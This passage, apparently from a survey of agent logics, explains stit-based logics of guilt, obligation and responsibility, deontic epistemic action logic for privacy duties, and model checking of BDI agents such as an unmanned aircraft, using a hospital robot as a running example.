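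In the logic described so far, an action has its effect at the moment of choice. Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of \`Mens Rea'*, moves the effect to the next state, so [a xstit]φ means that φ holds in every next state that the agent's present choice allows. He argues that acting takes time and that computer scientists usually model actions this way. The instantaneous logics also become undecidable, with no finite set of axioms, once they cover groups of agents. Broersen's logic has a complete set of axioms, three of which connect knowledge with action (X means "in the next state"):

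- KXφ → K[a xstit]φ. An agent knows only those things about the next state that it is knowingly seeing to itself.
- K[a xstit]φ → XKφ. An agent remembers the effects of what it knowingly did.
- ◇K[a xstit]φ → K◇[a xstit]φ. If an agent can do something knowingly, it knows that it has a choice that would do it.

Under the first axiom, agents cannot know what others are choosing at the same moment. Even if the nurse radios that she is about to open the door, the robot cannot know that it will open unless this is already settled. Meyer and colleagues regard such ignorance as a fundamental property of agency, but people often rely on each other's announcements before anything is settled.

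### Grades of guilt

Criminal law usually requires both a guilty act and a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. Broersen starts with the act, which must be voluntary. In one example, a man thrown off a building survives by landing on a passer-by, who dies. The man knew that he would hit the passer-by but had no alternative. Broersen therefore adds to "sees to it that" the condition that the outcome was not already settled. This condition does not exclude the case of a train passenger who unknowingly carries a disease and fatally infects the person in the next seat, because the passenger could have sat elsewhere. Broersen therefore also considers requiring that the agent acted knowingly.

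He takes five grades of guilty mind from American law. In order of decreasing guilt, a person may act purposefully, knowingly, recklessly (aware of the risk) or negligently (unaware of something a reasonable person would have noticed). The fifth grade is strict liability, under which the person's state of mind is irrelevant.

Broersen leaves purposeful acts for later work. He expresses the other four grades through kinds of obligation, and treats strict liability and negligence alike. A special proposition V marks a violation of the rules. The ordinary obligation to see to φ is defined as follows:

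O[a xstit]φ = □(¬[a xstit]φ → [a xstit]V)

On every history, if the agent does not guarantee φ, it guarantees a violation. The other kinds of obligation replace the condition before the arrow. For the duty to let patients sleep, with [r] now short for [r xstit], the conditions are:

| Duty | Condition for a violation | In words | Broersen's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | ¬[r]sleep | The robot does not guarantee their sleep | Strict liability, negligence |
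| OK | ¬K[r]sleep | It does not knowingly guarantee their sleep | Recklessness |
| OK′ | K¬[r]sleep | It knows that it is not guaranteeing their sleep | Between recklessness and knowledge |
| OK″ | K[r]¬sleep | It knowingly wakes them | Knowledge |

A robot that knows its motor is loud enough to wake everybody violates all four duties. One that knows only that the noise *might* wake them violates the first three, and the robot with the faulty sensor violates the first two.

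OK, the formula for recklessness, matches the legal grade poorly. A reckless person is aware of a risk, but the robot with the faulty sensor violates OK even if it is unaware that its motor might be loud. OK is also stricter than O, the formula for strict liability. If the robot lets the patients sleep without being certain that it is doing so, it violates OK but not O. Broersen notes that OK implies O, though he presents strict liability as the duty that allows the fewest excuses. OK′ fits recklessness better because it requires awareness. Negligence has no formula, since the logic has no "reasonable person" to compare the robot with.

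Broersen also proposes versions in which the agent *knowingly* brings about the violation, to reflect the principle that ignorance of the law is no defence. In these versions, an agent that has a duty knows about that duty. The original versions fit the principle better, because they apply whether or not the agent knows the rule.

### Doing something intentionally

The highest grade, acting purposefully, needs an operator for intention, which the 2009 logic lacks. *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action* (Broersen 2011) distinguishes the choice an agent in fact makes, the choice it knows or believes it is making, and the choice it makes intentionally. With I for intention, waking patients as a foreseen side effect is written K[r]wake ∧ ¬I[r]wake. Replacing knowledge with belief allows for intentional actions that fail, and weakening the attitude further represents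 mere attempts.

In Broersen's logic, intention accompanies a present action, whereas Bratman's theory and most BDI logics deal mainly with intentions about the future. A robot that crosses the ward on purpose at eleven has an intention in Broersen's sense, even if it made no plan at nine.

Caroline Semmling and Heinrich Wansing had already added belief, desire and intention to stit logic in 2008, with as few assumptions as they could. In their logic, as Meyer and colleagues present it, each attitude is a list of propositions, and the agent intends φ if φ is on its intention list. Three conditions apply:

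1. No list contains an impossible proposition.
2. If φ is on a list, so is everything that follows logically from φ.
3. No two intended propositions exclude each other.

The robot can believe that delivering will wake patients and intend to deliver without intending to wake anybody, because no condition connects the belief list to the intention list. An agent that intends φ and intends ψ also doesn't have to intend both together. The third condition requires only that each pair of intentions be compatible. A robot may therefore intend to deliver the medicine, intend to use the lift if it delivers the medicine, and intend not to use the lift, since it could fulfil any two of these intentions, though not all three. A stronger condition could require every finite set of intentions to be jointly possible, but Meyer and colleagues say it is unclear how to express this as an axiom. The other two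 lists have no such condition even for pairs, so the robot can believe both that the lift works and that it doesn't.

### What an agent ought to do

The philosopher John Horty defines obligation by comparing choices. Every history has a value, which measures how good it is by the standards of morality, law or the hospital. One choice is at least as good as another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do. A choice is optimal if no other choice is better in this sense. An agent ought to see to φ if φ is true on every history of every optimal choice.

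Suppose the hospital assigns these values:

| Robot's choice | Nurse waits at the door | Nurse stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 6 | 0 |
| Service passage | 10 | 4 |
| Charging bay | 3 | 3 |

The service passage is best in both columns, so the robot ought to take it and ought to let the patients sleep. It has no obligation to get the medicine delivered, because even its best choice cannot guarantee that.

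If a fruitless trip through the passage is worth only 1, the robot does better to take the passage when the nurse is there and to stay in its bay when she isn't. Neither choice is better in both cases, so both are optimal, and the robot isn't obliged to pick either. It still ought to let the patients sleep, because they sleep whichever it picks.

Horty's account has trouble with agents that don't know which choice is best. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) retells three of his puzzles. In each, somebody has placed a coin on a table and covered it, and an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or decline to bet. The puzzles differ only in the payment for declining.

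| Right bet | Wrong bet | No bet | What the agent knows it ought to do, on Horty's original account |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €0 | €5 | Bet |
| €10 | €0 | €10 | Nothing about whether to bet |
| €10 | €0 | €0 | Win |

In the first puzzle, betting on heads is best if the coin shows heads, and betting on tails is best if it shows tails. The agent therefore knows that it ought to bet, although it may lose a guaranteed €5 by doing so. In the second puzzle, declining pays as much as a correct bet and carries no risk, so the agent ought to decline. The original account doesn't give this result, because a correct bet is also optimal. In the third, the agent knows that it ought to win but has no way of knowingly doing so.

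Horty's solution uses action types. Betting on heads is the same type of action whichever way the coin lies, and an agent that can't see the coin can choose only between types. *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) adds these types to the logic. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept that this solves the puzzles, but object to two of its requirements. Knowledge has to concern moments alone, so the ordinary knowledge operator can no longer express that an agent knows what it is doing. The same types must also be available at moments that an agent can't tell apart, and nobody has found a finite set of axioms for this requirement.

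They instead distinguish two kinds of "ought". The *objective* ought is Horty's original. For the *subjective* ought, one choice is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well in every situation that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. Each choice in the coin puzzles then has two payoffs, one for heads and one for tails.

| Payment for not betting | Bet on heads | Bet on tails | No bet | Subjective ought |
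|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | None about whether to bet |
| €10 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 10, 10 | Don't bet |
| €0 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 | Bet, with no duty to win |

In the first row, no choice beats another. In the second, declining beats both bets, and in the third, each bet beats declining. This gives a sensible answer to all three puzzles, and an agent always knows what it subjectively ought to do.

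But comparing payoffs case by case ignores probability. If the agent is 90 per cent sure that the coin shows heads, a bet on heads is worth €9 on average, yet the first row of the table stays the same. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds a third, belief-based ought, which requires whatever results from every choice with the highest expected value. In this example, the agent then ought to bet on heads.

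The belief-based ought can conflict with the objective one. If the coin is fair and declining pays €6, each bet is worth €5 on average, so given its beliefs the agent ought to decline. Objectively it ought to bet, because one of the two bets would win €10. Both oughts are correct, but the belief-based one is useful to someone deciding what to do, and the objective one to someone who has seen the coin.

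### Kinds of responsibility

*A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) combines operators for what is settled, seeing to it, knowledge, belief, intention, and the objective, subjective and belief-based oughts in one language. In this logic, an agent believes something if it assigns it probability 1. An agent is responsible for an outcome if its involvement deserves blame or praise under a given system of rules. Ramírez Abarca's thesis, *Logics of Responsibility* (2023), counts programs and robots as possible agents.

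There are three kinds of responsibility, and each has an active form, for bringing φ about, and a passive form, for letting φ happen.

| Kind | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [a]φ | φ ∧ ¬[a]¬φ |
| Informational | K[a]φ | φ ∧ K¬[a]¬φ |
| Motivational | I[a]φ | φ ∧ I¬[a]¬φ |

The passive formulas are too broad, since a doctor on holiday abroad would count as passively responsible for the robot waking patients just because she does not prevent it. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) corrects this by requiring that the agent could have prevented the outcome. For causal responsibility, the added condition is ◇[a]¬φ. For the other two kinds, it is ◇K[a]¬φ, meaning that the agent could have knowingly prevented φ.

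Even with this correction, an agent can be blamed for failing to prevent each of several outcomes when it could not have prevented them all. Meyer and colleagues imagine a guard who could have stopped either of two prisoners, each at a different exit, but not both. They use the example to criticise a different definition of "could have prevented", but under the corrected formula the guard is also responsible for each escape.

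The active motivational formula has another fault, which comes from how the logic represents intention. An agent's intentions are sets of histories that it considers possible before choosing, and it intends φ if φ is true throughout one of these sets. The intentions stay the same whatever it chooses. Suppose the robot intends to wake the patients but stays in its bay. I[r]wake is still true, so the 2022 formula makes the robot responsible for waking patients who are still asleep. This is a counterexample to the 2022 paper's claim that the active form always implies the passive form, because the passive form requires φ to be true. The 2023 version removes the counterexample by requiring that an agent also knowingly see to φ to be motivationally responsible for it.

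This treatment of intention does avoid Semmling and Wansing's three-way conflict. Any two intention sets must overlap, and their overlap is itself an intention set, so it must also overlap with any third set.

How much blame an agent deserves depends on how it acted and on which duty it broke. In the 2023 version, blame is low for causal responsibility alone, medium if the agent also has informational responsibility, and high if it has motivational responsibility as well. Blame is greatest if the agent broke both an objective and a subjective duty, lower if it broke only a subjective one, and lowest if it broke only an objective one.

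The ranking is harder to accept when someone tries to do harm without being sure of success. A poisoner may intend to kill without knowing whether the dose is lethal. If the victim dies, the 2023 version assigns only causal responsibility, because the poisoner did not *knowingly* kill. The 2022 version takes the intention into account but still ranks the blame below that for a foreseen side effect. Under the legal grades that Broersen lists, the poisoner acted purposefully and belongs in the highest grade.

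### Two complaints against the robot

In the first case the robot knows that its motor is loud and takes the corridor anyway, to deliver the medicine. Its only intention is the set of histories, h1 and h3, on which the medicine arrives. On h3 the patients stay asleep, so the robot does not intend to wake them. It wakes them knowingly, and it could knowingly have let them sleep by taking the service passage.

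In the second case the sensor is faulty. The motor is loud, but for all the robot knows it could be silent. Whether the robot has a *subjective* duty to use the passage depends on what the corridor would be worth with a silent motor. Suppose the corridor is faster, so that a silent trip along it would be worth 12 with the nurse at the door and 5 without her. The corridor is then better if the motor is silent and the passage is better if it is loud, so the robot has no subjective duty to guarantee the patients' sleep. If a silent trip along the corridor is worth only as much as the passage (10 and 4), the passage is never worse and may be better, so the robot subjectively ought to take it.

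| Case | True on the actual history | Duties broken | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot knows the motor is loud | K[r]wake ∧ ¬I[r]wake | Objective and subjective | Middling, at the most serious level of duty |
| Faulty sensor, corridor better if silent | [r]wake ∧ ¬K[r]wake | Objective only | Low, at a less serious level |
| Faulty sensor, corridor no better | [r]wake ∧ ¬K[r]wake | Objective and subjective | Low, at the most serious level |

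The theory rightly distinguishes the last two rows, because a robot that doesn't know whether it is noisy deserves more blame if it could have avoided the risk without giving anything up. With the belief operator, the hospital can describe a robot that wrongly believes its motor is silent. If the corridor would be better with a silent motor, that robot did what it ought to have done given its beliefs, even though it broke an objective duty. The hospital would do better to repair the sensor than to change how the robot makes decisions.

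The first case works only because the service passage is open. If it is closed, h3 and h4 disappear, and the medicine can arrive only on h1, where the patients wake. The patients then wake throughout the robot's intention set, so the robot intends to wake them. This is the side-effect problem again, and it follows from an axiom in the 2023 paper, □Kφ → Iφ, by which an agent intends whatever it would know to be true whichever choice it made. A robot therefore wakes people intentionally if it has no quiet route, but has no intention of waking them if it has one and ignores it.

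The effect on praise is stranger. Suppose the passage is closed and the medicine is so urgent that even a fruitless trip is better than staying in the bay. Taking the corridor is then the only optimal choice. Since patients wake whenever the robot takes the corridor, it ought to wake them, both objectively and subjectively. It does so knowingly and intentionally, and it could have let them sleep. The formulas therefore assign it the highest degree of praise for waking the patients, whereas a person would praise it for trying to deliver the medicine and would tolerate the noise.

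### Perfect minds and open proofs

These verdicts depend on the logic's idealised assumption that an agent always knows what it knows, what it doesn't know and what it intends. A real robot may have a goal in one module that its reporting software cannot read. It would then have an intention it doesn't know about, which the formulas cannot represent.

As in the standard logics of belief, the agent also knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Suppose the robot has a map of the bedrooms and a correct reading of its motor's volume, but has never worked out from them that it will wake people. In the logic, it still wakes them knowingly, so it gets middling blame where a court might find negligence. Intentions and duties also extend to all their logical consequences.

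Another axiom, Kφ → [a]φ, implies that an agent sees to everything it knows. If the robot knows that it is raining, it sees to it that it is raining. The robot is not responsible for the rain, however, because responsibility also requires that the agent could have prevented the outcome.

The 2022 paper gives definitions but proves no theorems about them. The 2019 logic of objective and subjective oughts has a sound and complete set of axioms. Ramírez Abarca proves that the axioms of the full 2023 logic, which leaves out belief, are sound, but whether they are complete is still open. He proves completeness for a variant in which each history has two separate values, one for objective oughts and one for subjective oughts. The variant drops the axiom that an agent never subjectively ought to do the opposite of what it objectively ought to do. The hospital could then judge the robot by one set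 of values for what was actually best and an unrelated set for what was best given what the robot knew.

Broersen's papers are listed among the publications of Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, which the European Research Council funded under a 2013 call. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the project aimed to automate the checking of responsibility, liability and risk. A program would take models of an intelligent system, its environment and a set of rules such as a legal code, and work out who is responsible for what. The plan was to translate the logics into formalisms that already have fast model checkers and theorem provers. The 2023 logic is still some way from this, since Ramírez Abarca leaves its decidability, complexity and use in working systems to future research.

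## Deontic epistemic action logic: obligations about who may know what

In the complaint about noise, the robot's knowledge affected how much blame it deserved. Other duties are about knowledge itself. The nurse ought to know the patient's dose, and a visitor in the corridor ought not to. *Deontic logic and computer-supported computer ethics* (van den Hoven and Lokhorst, 2002) presents a language for such duties, called deontic epistemic action logic (DEAL).

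DEAL grew out of four debates in computer ethics, about intellectual property, privacy, equal access to information and the responsibility to inform others. The duties in all four combine obligation (O), knowledge (K), belief (B) and seeing to it (stit), and DEAL uses a standard operator for each. K and B carry a subscript for the agent, and permission, Pφ, is short for ¬O¬φ. The stit operator, written [a stit: φ], comes from a 2001 book by Belnap, Perloff and Xu. In this version, φ must not have been settled before the agent's choice, so no agent can see to it that a logical truth holds.

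The knowledge operator K distinguishes the dose being 5 mg from someone knowing that it is, and the stit ("sees to it that") operator identifies who has to inform the nurse. Without stit, one could write that the nurse ought to know the dose, but not that the robot has to tell her.

DEAL was at first more a shared vocabulary than a finished logic. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst report that others had studied O together with stit, but that nobody had studied deontic, epistemic and action operators together. Broersen's logic of guilty minds later combined all three, with a different stit operator.

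### How the order of operators changes the duty

Let d stand for "the dose is 5 mg", and let r, n and v be the robot, the nurse and the visitor.

| Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| O[r stit: Kₙd] | The robot ought to see to it that the nurse knows the dose |
| [r stit: OKₙd] | The robot brings it about that the nurse ought to know the dose, for instance by assigning her to the patient |
| KᵣO[r stit: Kₙd] | The robot knows that it ought to inform the nurse |
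| O¬[r stit: Kᵥd] | The robot ought not to see to it that the visitor knows the dose |
| O[r stit: ¬Kᵥd] | The robot ought to see to it that the visitor does not know the dose |
| ¬O[r stit: Kᵥd] | The robot has no duty to inform the visitor, though it may be free to |

Suppose the visitor reads the dose from a label that a pharmacist left on the trolley. The robot has not broken the duty O¬[r stit: Kᵥd], because it didn't inform him. It has broken O[r stit: ¬Kᵥd], which requires it to keep him from knowing the dose. This second duty is too strict when the visitor could never have learned the dose anyway. The robot's choice then makes no difference to his ignorance, so the robot has not seen to it that he is ignorant and has failed in its duty.

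Rights fit the same pattern. *Reasoning about Epistemic Rights* (Li, 2025) analyses one person's claim-right to know something as another's duty to see to it that she knows it, which leads to a duty to inform her. Someone can fulfil the duty to inform without ensuring that the other person knows. For example, a doctor who explains a diagnosis to a half-asleep patient has informed her, but she may not know it afterwards.

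Delegation is harder to express. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst highlight a postulate that one agent cannot see to it that a different agent sees to something. The robot therefore cannot fulfil a duty to see to it that a second robot informs the nurse. It can only change what the second robot is permitted or obliged to do, which does not guarantee that the second robot will inform the nurse.

### From formulas to agents

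In his 2007 doctoral thesis, *SophoLab*, Wiegel combined DEAL with JACK, a commercial platform for BDI agents that extends Java. He wanted agents that could make some moral judgements and give some account of how they reached them, but he did not claim that such agents have free will or consciousness.

His design principles require agents to be proactive, reactive and social, like those of Wooldridge and Jennings, and to decide for themselves when to update their information. The agents build their behaviour from small plans they can recombine while running. They also need ordinary goals alongside moral ones, since an agent with only the goal of being moral would have little practical use.

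The translation into code goes piece by piece:

| In the logic | In JACK |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and belief | A table of facts, with no distinction between the two |
| Seeing to it that φ | A plan whose steps pursue a goal or send a message |
| Obligation | A plan with conditions that determine when it runs |
| Desire | An event that represents a goal |
| Intention | The plan that the agent selects |

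JACK selects plans much as AgentSpeak does. When a doctor changes the dose, this posts an event, and the robot's plan for informing nurses sends the new dose to a nurse if she is looking after the patient.

In DEAL, the nurse can know that the dose is 5 mg only if it is, but the translation into code loses this requirement and treats a wrong dose in her table of facts the same as a right one. Wiegel used the formulas only to specify the agents' behaviour, and the agents do not reason with them. One proposition he defended with the thesis was that combined modal logics are excellent for modelling moral behaviour but "of little use" for implementing it.

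Bans caused a particular difficulty because an agent can have a plan for telling the nurse the dose, but there is no plan for *not* telling the visitor. Wiegel points out that a command like "thou shalt not kill" forbids an outcome that countless different acts could produce. His solution is to check the expected outcome of every plan against a list of forbidden states. The robot would then rule out reading the dose aloud, showing it on its screen and handing over the chart, if it could predict that each would inform the visitor. This works best in a narrow setting, where the designer can anticipate the outcomes.

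Messages that are harmless separately, such as "Ann is in ward 4" and "everybody in ward 4 gets 5 mg", can also reveal the dose together. In *A Dynamic Logic for Privacy Compliance*, Aucher, Boella and van der Torre consider policies that state only what people may know, from which a security monitor derives the permitted actions. Such policies suit the hospital's purpose better than a list of banned messages, but monitoring is harder because the monitor must track what each person can already infer.

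### The life-insurance experiment

The main test, first published in *Privacy, deontic epistemic action logic and software agents* (Wiegel, van den Hoven and Lokhorst, 2005), simulated an application for life insurance. The client sends personal details to an administrator and medical details to a medical underwriter. The underwriter may consult the insurer's physician, who can ask the client's physician about a specific ailment if the client has consented in writing.

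Each item of data carries a label for its "sphere", the setting in which people may use it. For example, medical details that the client provides for the application may not go to the marketing department. The idea of spheres comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that an advantage in one part of life should not bring advantages in another. Wiegel also made each piece of information an agent, with the goals of keeping itself accurate, informing everyone entitled to it and refusing everyone else. He hoped such an agent would avoid the conflicts of interest that a human owner of the data might have.

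The runs showed that the code could represent the roles, rights and duties. Individual plans were simple, usually with one to four variables in their conditions, but the connections between plans and events soon became hard to follow, even with software tools. Once the basic parts were in place, adding agents was fairly easy. Representing information as agents gave more control over its spread but required more messages and longer processing.

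Wiegel had expected to treat requests for information and changes in the data alike, as events that trigger a duty to inform. JACK required separate plans for them, which led him to notice a moral difference. Someone who asks already suspects there is something to know, but a person affected by a change may not know the data exist, and so depends more on others to do their duty.

These results show that the duties can be programmed, but not that the agents handle hard cases well. In one of several hard cases that Wiegel lists, the client's physician notices a false statement about a matter that the consent doesn't cover. If his duty to tell the truth requires him to inform the insurer and his duty to protect privacy forbids it, standard deontic logic yields a contradiction. JACK can rank the two plans and run the higher one. In the thesis's worked example, the plan meant for explicit moral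 reasoning is empty, and a fixed order determines which plan runs.

The formulas need testing too. One of them covers permission to delegate:

P[x stit: φ] → P[x stit: P[y stit: φ]]

Under Wiegel's general formula, if x may do something, x may also permit y to do it, so a permission could spread from person to person without limit. This conflicts with Wiegel's table of roles and rights, in which the medical underwriter may use the client's medical data but may not pass on that right.

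### After the robot has disclosed the dose

DEAL takes over the weaknesses of standard deontic logic, including its trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which tell an agent what to do after it has broken another obligation. Suppose the robot tells the visitor the dose. Let t stand for this disclosure, and w for the robot's reporting a disclosure to the patient. The hospital accepts four statements:

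1. O¬t: the robot ought not to disclose the dose.
2. O(¬t → ¬w): it ought to be that, if the robot doesn't disclose the dose, it doesn't report a disclosure.
3. t → Ow: if it does disclose the dose, it ought to report this.
4. t: it has disclosed the dose.

The first two imply O¬w, and the last two imply Ow. The axiom Oφ → ¬O¬φ makes this a contradiction, although the hospital's rules are sensible. The same pattern appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, where the breach is a broken promise and the remedy is an apology.

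Moving the obligation operator doesn't help. If the third statement becomes O(t → w), it already follows from the ban, because the robot discloses nothing in any ideal world. For the same reason, the ban also implies that it ought to be that if the robot discloses the dose, it then tells the whole hospital. If the second statement becomes ¬t → O¬w, it follows merely from the fact that the robot has disclosed the dose.

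One repair uses conditional obligations like those of Dignum and colleagues. O(w | t) means that the robot reports the disclosure in the best situations where there has been one. The hospital can make all its rules consistent by ranking no disclosure and no report highest, a reported disclosure lower and an unreported one lowest. But O(w | t) and t no longer imply that the robot has an unconditional obligation to report. Adding a rule that they do brings back the contradiction, because the robot still doesn't report in the best situations overall. The designer has to distinguish two kinds of "ought", one for what would have been ideal and one for what to do now.

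Another repair is to add time to the logic. Before the disclosure, the robot ought to keep quiet. Afterwards, every remaining future contains the disclosure, and the best of them also contain a report, so the robot ought to report it. This fits the case well but doesn't cover remedies that must accompany the breach. For example, if the robot reads out the dose in the corridor, it ought at least to whisper, but it can no longer do so once the breach is settled.

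A JACK agent avoids the contradiction because it contains no ideal worlds. The disclosure is an event that triggers a plan for reporting, much as entering the ward triggers the duty to disinfect in BOID. But the plan does not represent reporting as second best, so the designer has to program the ban separately.

### When a duty to know implies a wrong

In 1967 the logician Lennart Åqvist found a problem that arises only from combining obligation with knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation* illustrates it with a bank guard called Jones, who ought to know that a robbery is taking place. *On Knowledge and Obligation* (2012), a survey of logics that join the two notions, discusses it as the paradox of the knower.

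Suppose the hospital robot guards the medicine cupboard, and let s stand for "somebody is stealing medicine":

1. Somebody is stealing medicine, and the robot ought to know it: s and OKᵣs.
2. Whatever the robot knows is true, so Kᵣs → s is a logical truth.
3. In standard deontic logic, if φ → ψ is a logical truth, so is Oφ → Oψ. Therefore OKᵣs → Os.
4. So Os: it ought to be that somebody is stealing medicine.

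The rule in the third step is called inheritance. Its better-known oddities are fairly harmless. For example, if the robot ought to tell the nurse the dose, then it ought to be that it tells the nurse or the visitor. Here the result is worse, because the hospital also forbids theft, and Os and O¬s contradict each other. The problem appears even with a very weak logic of knowledge, as Li notes, so the S5 axioms about knowing what one knows do not cause it.

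Stit does not prevent the paradox, because whatever an agent sees to is true. If the robot ought to see to it that the nurse knows that a patient's heart has stopped, it follows that the heart ought to have stopped. DEAL's duties to inform produce the paradox for every piece of bad news. By contraposition, if it ought to be that nobody steals, then it ought to be that the robot doesn't know of any theft, since it can know of a theft only if there is one.

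Replacing knowledge with belief blocks the derivation, because beliefs can be false. Wiegel's tables of facts in effect make this replacement. But if the hospital forbids theft and requires the robot to believe that a theft is happening, then in every ideal world nobody steals and the robot falsely believes that someone is stealing.

A conditional duty works better. O(Kᵣs | s) means that in the best situations where there is a theft, the robot knows about it. Inheritance then yields only O(s | s), which is trivial. As with the disclosure, deriving what the robot ought to do now requires a further rule.

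Åqvist published his own solution in *Deontic Tense Logic With Historical Necessity, Frame Constants* (2014), using a logic of time and of what is already settled. In a simple logic of this kind, a theft in progress is part of every future still possible, and the robot knows about it in the best ones. "It ought to be that somebody is stealing" is then still true, but only in the trivial sense that every settled fact ought to be so. One can restrict "ought" to matters that are still open, but this gives up inheritance, because whether the robot knows about the theft is still open, while the theft itself is settled.

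Rejecting inheritance altogether removes the paradox, but it also removes inferences that a hospital needs. If the robot ought to tell the nurse the dose and the time of the next one, it should follow that the robot ought to tell her the dose. A designer would have to find a weaker rule that keeps this inference and excludes the one about theft.

Hulstijn's *Need to Know* instead changes what the agent has to know. The robot guard's duty is to know the answer to a question, such as whether anybody is stealing medicine. A simple version is O(Kᵣs ∨ Kᵣ¬s). This doesn't imply s, and in an ideal world the robot knows that the cupboard is safe. If there is a theft, the robot can fulfil its duty only by knowing of it. Hulstijn proposes the logic for access control, where each role in an organisation has things its holder needs to know.

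This is the most natural repair for the hospital, because the nurse needs to know the dose, whatever it is. But somebody has to choose the questions in advance, and a duty to know whether medicine is being stolen doesn't require a robot to notice that somebody is switching the labels. The duty also applies when nothing is wrong, so a robot that must keep the nurse informed of whether a patient's heart is beating has to report continually, unless the hospital arranges things so that she can safely infer the answer from its silence.

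## Verified BDI agents: aircraft and robots bound by rules

Before its robot starts work, the hospital wants to know whether the program could ever break a rule. Aviation regulators have the same question about unmanned aircraft. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster say that methods for certifying such systems are urgently needed. They leave the high-level decisions to a BDI program, then search all its possible runs for one that breaks a rule.

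### How the search works

The tool for this is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker for BDI programs that extends one developed at NASA for ordinary Java programs. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, describe its property language, which adds four operators to linear temporal logic. Bφ means that the agent believes φ, Gφ that it has φ as a goal, Iφ that it intends φ, and Aα that it does the action α. (G and A are also names of temporal operators in other logics, so the formulas below spell out "always" and "eventually".)

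AJPF evaluates the first three operators by checking the agent's stored data, so it needs no accessible worlds. This avoids the side-effect problem but loses useful inferences. If the program stores "the lift is broken", the property that the agent believes the lift doesn't work can fail unless someone has connected the two statements.

To search the runs, AJPF executes the program in a closed environment and tests the property at every state. Where several things could happen next, it follows one possibility to the end, then backs up and tries another. Many branches come from the agent's inputs. The engineer replaces the sensors with a small program that can supply any allowed combination of reports, and AJPF tries them all. It stops when it finds a run that breaks the property or has no new states to examine. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of branches, so a check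 can take minutes, hours or days.

Suppose the hospital relaxes its ban and lets the robot cross the isolation ward when the infection-control team has cleared it by radio. The property to check is:

always(A enter(isolation) → B cleared(isolation))

The programmer has written this plan for reaching a ward W:

```
+!at(W) : lift(broken), cleared(isolation)
        <- drive_to(isolation_door); enter(isolation); drive_to(W).
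```

The plan looks safe because its context mentions the clearance, but AJPF would find a run like this one:

| Step | What happens | Does the robot believe it has clearance? | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lift is broken, and the robot selects the plan | Yes | Holds |
| 2 | The robot drives to the door of the isolation ward | Yes | Holds |
| 3 | The team withdraws the clearance, and the robot deletes the belief | No | Holds, because the robot is still outside |
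| 4 | The robot executes the next step of its plan and enters | No | Broken |

A BDI program checks a plan's context when it selects the plan, but not again before each step, so a robot can still enter after its clearance is withdrawn during the drive. A tester would find this error only by withdrawing the clearance at that point. The programmer can fix it by making entry a subgoal whose plan requires clearance, provided the robot selects that plan and enters in the same cycle.

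Properties can also include the robot's reasons. For example, always(A enter(isolation) → I deliver(urgent)) means that the robot enters isolation only while it intends an urgent delivery. A camera at the door could record each entry but not its purpose. Fisher (2015) sees the point of the method as verifying both what a system tries to do and why it decided to try. However, the check is informative only if the program's labels are accurate. If a programmer uses "deliver(urgent)" for a trip to the charging bay, the property can hold while the robot crosses the ward to recharge.

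### The Rules of the Air

Webster and colleagues built a virtual unmanned aircraft controlled by an agent called the Executive. They wrote the agent in Gwendolen, a BDI language with plans much like those of AgentSpeak. The Executive guides the aircraft through eleven phases of flight, from waiting at the airport ramp to taxiing in at the destination. It repeatedly requests updates from seven subsystems, including the fuel gauge, the route planner and a sensor for nearby aircraft.

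The study lists 23 properties. Seven come from the UK's Rules of the Air, and most of the others come from expert interviews about airmanship, the unwritten good practice of competent pilots.

| Rule of the Air | Property checked | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right | If the Executive believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes that it is in its emergency-avoidance phase | The route planner turns the aircraft right |
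| No taxiing without permission | If it believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance | The flight controls follow the cleared route |
| Stay at least 500 feet from people, vessels, vehicles and structures | If it is flying and believes the sensor has given a 500-foot alert, it eventually believes it is in the emergency-avoidance phase | The sensor gives the alert in time |
| In certain cases, do not set off for an aerodrome that has poor visibility and cannot be reached by radio | If it is at the ramp and believes these conditions hold, it stays there | The weather reports are right |

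The formula for the first rule is also used for two other rules about collisions. It doesn't specify a right turn, because the planner handles the turn. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that changed phase a minute after a collision would still satisfy the formula. Webster and colleagues defend their translations as adequate given the design of the other components. That is reasonable, but it means the case for safety also depends on those components.

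One airmanship property is a commitment strategy that requires the Executive to reach a point from which it keeps the goal of completing its mission until it believes the mission is complete. This is close to what Rao and Georgeff call blind commitment. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that this strategy doesn't let the agent give up an impossible mission, and that a designer might prefer a strategy that does. A companion property requires the Executive to eventually drop both the goal and the intention for good once it believes the mission is complete.

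The first set of checks included only alerts, but the 500-foot rule concerns distance. Webster and colleagues therefore added a simple model of two aircraft approaching head-on at the same altitude. The model gives the Executive the belief that the separation is under 500 feet exactly when it is, and they checked that the Executive never holds this belief. They repeated the check for sensor ranges from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre, and the property held each time.

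Tests in a flight simulator then showed a weakness in the model. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the smallest separation was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in the simulator. The modelled aircraft changed heading instantly, while the simulated one turned gradually. Giving the model a realistic turn rate reduced its smallest separation to 929 feet, and the property still held. Both this figure and the simulator's are above 500 feet, although the model still gave a larger separation than the simulator.

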